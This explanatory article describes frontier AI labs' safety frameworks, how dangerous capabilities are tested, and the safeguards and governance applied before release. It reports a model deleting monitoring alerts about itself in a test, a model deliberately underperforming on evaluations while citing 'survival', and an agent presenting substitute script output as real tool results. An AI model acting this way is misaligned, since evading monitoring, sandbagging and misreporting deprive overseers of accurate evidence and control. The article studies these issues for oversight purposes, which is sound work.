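# Preparedness frameworks at AI labs: how they govern release decisions and whether they survive changes of leadership

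## What is a preparedness framework?

A preparedness framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will handle the worst dangers those models could pose. It lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, the protections it will put in place if a model has them, and the people who decide whether to release the model. The name comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which calls its document the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The general term for these documents is safety framework, and people in the field usually call the companies labs.

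The documents apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define them similarly, as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. The models that qualify change as capabilities improve, and one that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it at the end of 2026.

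Labs also limit these documents to very large harms. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic (2023) used nearly the same figures in its first RSP. Labs deal with problems such as biased answers or invented court cases under other policies.

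### Why a lab might fear its own model

AI models develop skills, such as planning a cyberattack, as labs train them with enormous amounts of computing power. Nobody programs these skills in. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, said that the general trend of improvement is predictable but that the arrival of any particular skill, including the ability to build biological weapons, is very hard to predict. He compared this to a car industry in which each new car had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A lab doesn't fully know what a model can do until it has tested it, and after release many people outside the lab will test it too.

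Someone could deliberately use the model to do harm, or the model could do harm on its own by acting against what its developers or users intend, which researchers call misalignment. Someone could also steal the model. Anthropic separated the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one, since a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gets its dangerous abilities even if the lab never released it.

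The standard example is a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Help with biological weapons is among the dangers that labs most often cover, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Experts already have the know-how, so a model that helps them adds limited risk, but letting people with basic training build such weapons would be "a major increase in accessibility", as OpenAI put it in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Because the weapon is already known, the model only has to get an undertrained person through the steps, without inventing anything.

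### The if-then rule

A lab could respond by refusing to build such models at all, or by building them and judging each one as it comes. Safety frameworks take a course in between, which is to make a conditional promise. Amodei called it an "if-then structure": if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the lab will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. In general form:

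*If a model can do X, protections Y must be in place before the lab does Z.*

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two capability thresholds for each risk, High and Critical, each describing a level of dangerous ability. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For example, a model is High if it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent.

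OpenAI can still release a model that crosses the High threshold, but it must first do certain work and judge the safeguards good enough.

The conditional form has several advantages. It burdens the lab only when the dangerous ability appears. In its announcement of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) argued that it also gives a lab a direct incentive to finish its safety work, since a lab that must pause when that work falls behind can't continue until it catches up. The company compared the arrangement to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on the market. A lab that sets the condition in advance also does so before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect.

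One weakness of these frameworks is that the lab's own staff usually judge whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly from test scores and partly by "holistic judgment", and its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no number attached. Another weakness is that some thresholds and safeguards have not been defined. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for Critical biological capability, so its framework called for halting further development until it had. Anthropic's first RSP defined the next level of danger and promised to define the one after that by the time its models reached that next level, an approach the company candidly described as "building the airplane while flying it". Such gaps are probably unavoidable for systems nobody has built,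 but they make the commitments weaker.

The complaint persisted in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) acknowledged that the leading labs had published fuller frameworks but found that these had "weak teeth". It pointed to missing quantitative thresholds, missing independent audits and unclear authority over decisions.

### The four parts

The frameworks of the leading labs have four parts: the risks the lab tracks, the capability thresholds, the safeguards each threshold requires, and the people who decide. Smaller companies' frameworks are less consistent. METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published frameworks, but not in those from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the example of a novice trying to make a biological weapon shows how the parts fit together.

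OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons meet all these criteria. Other labs track overlapping but different sets of risks. According to METR, Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

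The threshold for High is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means the comparison is with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a model that only repeats what a textbook or search engine would have supplied does not meet the threshold. OpenAI's testers question the model about every stage from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. They also check whether it can operate relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and a determined user may find a way round the refusals.

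If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards in place. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist tricks, monitor use and ban offenders, or limit access to trusted customers. It must also secure the weights against theft. The safeguards don't have to be perfect, because the test is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once they are working.

The test results and the evidence on safeguards then go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

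### Where the frameworks came from

In 2023, in the months before the first framework was published, the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, were developing a general scheme for responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Anthropic credited them when it published the first RSP on 19 September 2023. Amodei said that no major AI company had published one before. He also told the British summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

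In October 2023, OpenAI announced in *Frontier risk and preparedness* that it was forming a Preparedness team to develop a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It published the resulting document on 18 December as the Preparedness Framework, marked as a beta. The framework had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below.

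Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The early frameworks mostly set rules for models that did not exist yet, and Dragan, King and Dafoe considered these risks "beyond the reach of present-day models". They expected to have the framework fully working by early 2025.

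Four days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, a company that cannot keep the risk below its threshold commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. They required little new of OpenAI, which had published its framework five months before Seoul. OpenAI cited that framework in its February 2025 progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, and said that a revision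 was on the way.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI and Minimax. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

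At the end of 2026, the five labs most worth comparing (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) all have a framework, and they keep revising them. Google DeepMind's reached version 3.1 in April, according to an update to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. By November, METR's *Published company policies* listed Anthropic's RSP at version 3.4. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

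### "Preparedness" and "readiness" at OpenAI

OpenAI uses "preparedness" for a document, a team and a job, so readers can easily mistake news about one for news about another.

The Preparedness Framework contains the rules, and the Preparedness team did the testing. In the beta version, OpenAI (2023) made the team responsible for designing and running the evaluations, forecasting new risks, and sending a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. The team could propose changes to the rules and ask for an urgent review, but it could not block a release. In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the team's name and had the SAG oversee the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", so on paper the framework can continue without the team.

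The post of Head of Preparedness is also older than the document. Aleksander Mądry, the team's first leader, already had the title in a statement to a US Senate forum (2023) dated 6 December, twelve days before the beta came out. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 at a salary of $550,000 (Rogelberg, 2025). In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The governance rules in both versions give the Head of Preparedness no vote and no veto. The holder's influence depends on how OpenAI uses the role and whether the chief executive listens.

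"Readiness" referred to different work. OpenAI had a separate team called AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level). Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the team advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready to handle increasingly powerful AI. The team and its predecessor, Policy Research, started OpenAI's programme of external red teaming (attack-testing by outsiders) and drove the first several system cards, the reports a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

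But neither team had any power over releases. Policy Research's only formal role in the beta was as one of the groups the Preparedness team would consult about safeguards. When OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness in October 2024, the company's executives and board lost a team of advisers, but the written procedure for releasing a model did not change.

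## How does a lab decide that a model is dangerously capable?

The written procedure for releasing a model starts with a decision about what the model can do. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, explains how OpenAI makes that decision. OpenAI first chooses which abilities to watch and describes how much of each would be dangerous, then tests new models against those descriptions. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

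### Which abilities OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A model that helped a thousand fraudsters steal a million dollars each would cause a billion dollars of damage, which is far below the threshold.

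OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category when the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It then measures that ability for every release the framework covers. A risk counts as measurable only if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. A risk is net new if, without frontier AI, nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost, or with that little skill.

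OpenAI can't track a danger that nobody knows how to test for, however bad it might be. It puts such dangers in its Research Categories, together with abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. The first, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging means performing so differently in tests and in real use that the tests lose their value. Autonomous replication and adaptation covers a model that can copy itself, resist being shut down and gather resources. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code. The last category is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI tracked until 2025. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

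Research Categories have no High or Critical level. OpenAI promises to study them, work on ways to measure them, and publish summaries where feasible. They can still affect a release, because if a model is High in a tracked category and tests show that it can undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would withstand that.

### The High and Critical thresholds

A model at the High level significantly increases an existing kind of danger, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind with "no ready precedent".

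In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can help novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which are deadly and spread easily. It also reaches Critical if, connected to the right equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results for the whole category because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones.

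In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the work of finding and using "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. A model is rated Critical if, with tools but no human help, it could find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

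For AI self-improvement, a model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a research agent of superhuman ability or a faster pace of progress, with improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 taking a fifth of the time they took in 2024 (four weeks, for instance) for several months.

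That speed test is the closest any of the six thresholds comes to a number. However, OpenAI could confirm that a model meets it only after months of extremely fast progress, although the Critical threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards during development. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator and offers the superhuman research agent as the leading one.

The other thresholds depend on words that reasonable people could read differently. Security engineers could disagree, for example, about whether a company network is "reasonably hardened." A critic's forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, expressed moderate worry about where the thresholds were set, especially for cybersecurity. It also complained that OpenAI had put almost nothing about the tests into the framework, so readers had to look for them in the system cards. The omission matters because a phrase like "meaningful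 assistance" gets most of its practical meaning from the tests.

### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's framework applies to any release that could plausibly reach a threshold the company's existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and old models released on new terms, such as with downloadable weights. The framework also covers agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier. If it isn't clear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

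OpenAI first puts each covered model through what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of things that stand in for the dangerous ability, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. For one test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up 52 biological procedures they had used themselves and introduced realistic mistakes for the model to find. Twelve other experts with PhDs then took the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the indicative threshold as 36.4%, the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, or roughly the third-best score of the twelve.

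OpenAI's staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that might affect how to read them, and send it to the SAG. The SAG then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as attack-testing by human experts, laboratory studies, or an assessment by an outside organisation.

A score above an indicative threshold doesn't settle the matter, because the SAG judges all the evidence together, and it has good reason to. A model with a web browser may look up the answers, and OpenAI warned in its system card for ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and carries out tasks for its user, that this could inflate scores. But the same discretion would let the SAG explain away an inconvenient result. If a model stays under the thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical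 and recommend nothing further, so OpenAI may run only the tests that take the fewest resources.

### What a failed test can prove

A test shows only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, so OpenAI tries to draw out as much as a capable attacker would. It uses the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). If it plans to release the weights, it should also retrain the model for the dangerous task. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because the public will have far more time with the model than the testers did and people keep finding better techniques.

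Refusals are one reason a test score can understate what a model knows. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time, while the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1% of the time. OpenAI attributed the Thinking model's lower score to these refusals. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal as a correct answer.

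If test results are lower bounds on a model's abilities, a high score can be good evidence that the model is dangerous, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is safe. A lab then has to decide how to treat a model that does well on the tests when nobody knows whether it could do the same in the real world. OpenAI has dealt with this by asking whether it can rule out the dangerous ability, as it did for cybersecurity in February 2026.

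### A worked case: GPT-5.3-Codex

In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, OpenAI placed the model below High in cybersecurity but expected later models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It also placed the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose system card came out on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

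OpenAI's staff began with past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. Each had required the attackers to find advanced exploits, run an attack from beginning to end, and work consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI chose one test for each skill.

OpenAI used professional-level "capture the flag" challenges to test how well GPT-5.3-Codex could find exploits. In each challenge, the model must break into a system or program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve tries. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.

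OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges because the rest had technical problems, and it gave the models neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the test was mainly useful for showing how often a model failed. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%.

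The third test, Cyber Range, has fifteen scenarios in which the model attacks a simulated network. The model gets sixteen attempts at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve scenarios (80%), GPT-5.2-Codex eight (53%) and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine (60%). In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex worked out without help that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used what it learned to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when the testers supplied key details.

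The model failed a scenario about evading defensive software. After setting off too many alarms, it found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts about its own activity. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model kept trying similar things without success.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests, but OpenAI didn't conclude that it had High capability. OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" because each test is easier than real life. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder and fight back. The High threshold is about hardened targets, and none of the three tests includes one.

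Outside testing suggested more modest capabilities. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had average success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular used different scaffolding for it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer attacks under realistic constraints. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as "a conservative deployment posture" that good results on warning tests can trigger.

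OpenAI still treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model met the definition. That seems a defensible reading of mixed evidence, but the margin may have been thin. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of operational consistency, which it tests with CVE-Bench. The two models' scores on that test, 87% and 90%, differ by about three attempts out of 102 (three runs of 34 challenges). If CVE-Bench was what kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, very little separated it from the model that OpenAI treated as High. The newer model improved much more on Cyber Range.

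OpenAI does sometimes rule out High capability, as it did for the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in AI self-improvement. One of the tests used twenty real problems that had each delayed a team at OpenAI for more than a day, and the model did slightly worse on them than its predecessor.

### Who has to prove what

Under the framework's wording, the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. Read strictly, this means that whoever thinks the model is dangerous has to prove it. If it is enough that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed the threshold, the burden of proof shifts to whoever thinks the model is safe. OpenAI has used this reasoning, or something close to it, for its first two High determinations. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) uses the same words about Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra.

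The case for moving the burden of proof is that wrongly treating a model as safe could be far more harmful than wrongly treating it as High. An unnecessary High rating subjects some legitimate users, such as security researchers, to checks and restrictions they didn't need, whereas OpenAI may release a model that helps cause a catastrophe if it wrongly judges the model safe.

This approach makes the label less informative about the model. When OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had written that it did not have definitive evidence of this.

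A more serious problem is that, in the cyber case, the burden shifted only after the model had passed all three tests. A model that misses one of them stays below High, even though OpenAI regards every score as a lower bound. To be consistent, OpenAI would have to ask whether the model would have reached High with better scaffolding or more attempts. The framework allows the SAG to ask this but doesn't require it to.

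### Biology, and the meaning of "meaningful"

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High because it believed that recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together push a model over the threshold. It explained that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High. A few weeks later, it gave the same precautionary reason for treating the thinking version of GPT-5 as High. NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the ChatGPT Agent decision as good practice for other developers.

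ChatGPT Agent's test scores alone would not have settled whether it was dangerously capable. On 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs (42%). On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, it beat the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts (63%) but not their consensus answers (80%). On a set of virology questions, it beat the human average of 40%, but so did every other model OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o.

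Researchers call a test like that last one saturated. Once every model passes it, it can't show which is more dangerous. OpenAI has responded by making its tests harder. It replaced its capture-the-flag challenges in 2025, after which models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower, and by February 2026 it had stopped reporting results on the high-school and college-level ones. Harder tests can distinguish strong models again, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody can use a single test to track models' progress from 2023 to the present.

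The deep dives gave OpenAI more evidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT Agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But when it couldn't get a biological design tool to run, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT Agent that rarely refused requests, and on average they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes and would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgment. The experts also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person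 back by months and cost thousands of dollars, but they worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

The undergraduate counts as a novice under OpenAI's definition, but the evidence could be read either way on whether the model's assistance was "meaningful". The model puts expert knowledge in reach of someone who is willing to persist, but a person who loses months to its mistakes has arguably not had much help. The framework gives no figure, such as a success rate or an amount of time saved, that would decide the question.

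A direct test would give one group of novices the model and another group only the tools available in 2021, then compare their progress on a harmless substitute task in a real laboratory. The tests OpenAI reported for ChatGPT Agent measured either the model's knowledge or experts' opinions of how much it would help other people.

### The same risk at three labs

Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe the danger differently. The table compares the current texts on biological and chemical weapons: OpenAI's version 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. Google DeepMind's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

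| Lab | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help that enables novices to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | For High, the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop and deploy a new weapon, with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | For the higher threshold, the best AI models of 2023 |
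| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: helps people with low to medium resources, with a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | Critical level: helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

The lower thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic look almost the same, but Anthropic's includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. A model that could help a novice produce a dangerous culture, but no more than that, might meet OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind separates its levels by the amount of harm, not by whether the weapon is new. A model that helps only with well-known agents could therefore reach Google DeepMind's Critical level but only OpenAI's High level.

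All three labs compare the model with a fixed point in the past, for good reason. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, every step might look small, and models could become very dangerous without any single release making a meaningful difference. OpenAI described this problem in connection with ChatGPT Agent. But the 2021 baseline becomes less realistic every year. In 2026 a would-be attacker who is denied one model can turn to many others, so a comparison with 2021 measures how much AI helps in total but not how much this particular release adds. The comparison also gets harder to run, because testers have to find novices and keep them away from AI tools that are now built into ordinary search engines.

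The labs also differ in how far they commit to particular tests. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches a Critical level. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the Critical level and may move the threshold if they judge it still distant. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but it also lets the lab change its own warning threshold after a model has reached it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tracked levels but criticised the continued reliance on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

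Anthropic doesn't name its tests in advance. When it dropped fixed tests in 2024, it said that they may miss new risks or flag danger too early, and that its best tests change too often. It instead asks for a strong argument based on the best evidence available at the time. This keeps Anthropic from being stuck with a saturated test, but it gives up some of the protection of choosing the test before knowing the result.

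### Models that can tell they are being tested

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. If a model can recognise a test and has some reason to do badly, its score may be far below its real ability, and better scaffolding won't necessarily close the gap.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. In some cases the model referred in its written reasoning to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, similar to those of earlier models. The behaviour seems to be occasional, but it appeared in the kind of test that labs use to decide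 whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as correct answers doesn't solve the problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. OpenAI says it will either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. The upper estimate is the sensible fallback, but testers need some idea of how much the model is holding back to make one.

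Anthropic has described a similar loss of confidence. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic expects that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It recommends that, once AI systems can automate AI research, developers consider the possibility that the systems have tampered with much of the key evidence about their own safety.

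## What must be in place before such a model is released?

Once OpenAI treats a model as High, it has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. The required safeguards depend on the danger. For biology, OpenAI requires security controls that protect the weights from theft, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. For cybersecurity, it requires both of these plus safeguards against misalignment, which must be working before its own staff use the model on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

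That last rule is surprisingly light, since a model that does much of a lab's research has many chances to tamper with the lab's safety work. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI should require misalignment safeguards for such a model too. OpenAI may do so anyway. In its notes on long-range autonomy, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for a model that is High in any category, but it leaves open whether it will ask for one.

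The framework requires no extra safeguards for a model below High. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) objected in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that this encourages the release of models with medium levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI deleted the word "medium" from version 2, but the beta already allowed OpenAI to release models that scored medium, so the deletion probably made little practical difference.

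### From a threshold to a Safeguards Report

OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. The following month, it released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as High.

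For each release, staff list the plausible ways the severe harm could happen. For each one, they choose a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works, and an "efficacy threshold", the result the safeguard has to achieve. The table shows how part of this exercise might look for a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The safeguards and measures in it are of the kinds OpenAI suggests.

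| How the harm could happen | Safeguard | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| The novice asks for help, using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round refusals) | Training the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks | The time and money expert attackers need to get a useful answer |
| The novice spreads innocent-looking questions over several weeks | Automated monitors that look at patterns of use, backed by human reviewers | The share of planted attempts the monitors catch, and how fast reviewers act |
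| OpenAI bans the novice, who opens a new account | Identity checks | The number of accounts testers can open before anyone notices |
| A thief copies the weights and passes them on | Security controls | Simulated break-ins |

Staff then write a Safeguards Report. It matches each path to harm with its safeguards, gives evidence on how well they work, assesses the remaining risk, and notes any important limitations in the information. Since many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones.

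The SAG reads the Safeguards Report together with the Capabilities Report. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on any model above High, but it may summarise or redact this information, and it doesn't promise to publish the Safeguards Report itself. Outsiders therefore may not learn which paths to harm the staff considered.

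The report replaced a much weaker method from the beta, under which OpenAI planned to rerun the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards switched on. A model trained to refuse will do badly on such tests because the tester asks plainly, so the results are little evidence of what a user who knows a jailbreak could get from it. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed", and the critic, who disliked much else in version 2, agreed that the new approach fixes the problem.

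### Safeguards against malicious users

OpenAI allows three kinds of argument that a malicious user won't cause severe harm. It requires at least one of them for every plausible path to that harm.

OpenAI could argue from robustness that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model. It could train the model to refuse, filter dangerous material out of its training data, or adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. To test these safeguards, it could hire experts to attack the model, offer the public rewards for jailbreaks, and run standard sets of known attacks. OpenAI also suggests looking at how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier products. The critic doubted that such a record could give much reassurance about a skilled team that repeatedly jailbreaks a new model. That seems right, because the few people who really try could succeed often even if the rate among ordinary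 users is low.

When OpenAI argues from usage monitoring, it accepts that some harmful answers will get through but claims it will catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The relevant measures are how many harmful conversations the monitors detect, how many false alarms they raise, how quickly human reviewers respond, and how long OpenAI takes to block a newly discovered jailbreak. Monitoring works better against a cyberattack campaign that needs the model's help for weeks than against someone who needs one good answer and can do the rest offline. The critic was still fairly relaxed about misuse of models that stay on a lab's own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the lab could then withdraw the model.

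The remaining argument, trust-based access, is that the people who can use the model won't misuse it. OpenAI could verify identities, limit the strongest abilities to customers it knows, or widen access in stages. The evidence it proposes is weak, because giving a wider group access and watching carefully for abuse can reveal misplaced trust only after the person has the model.

OpenAI can combine these arguments. If refusals fail against one harmful request in ten and monitors miss one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, provided the failures are independent. But a request disguised as vaccine research might get past both for the same reason, in which case the monitor adds much less protection than its own test score suggests.

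### Safeguards against a misaligned model

A misaligned model could cause the harm without a malicious user. OpenAI lists five claims that could rule this out, and again at least one must hold for each path to harm.

The simplest argument for release is that the model cannot carry out the harm by itself. This argument requires only tests of long-range autonomy, not safeguards, but it becomes harder to support as models improve.

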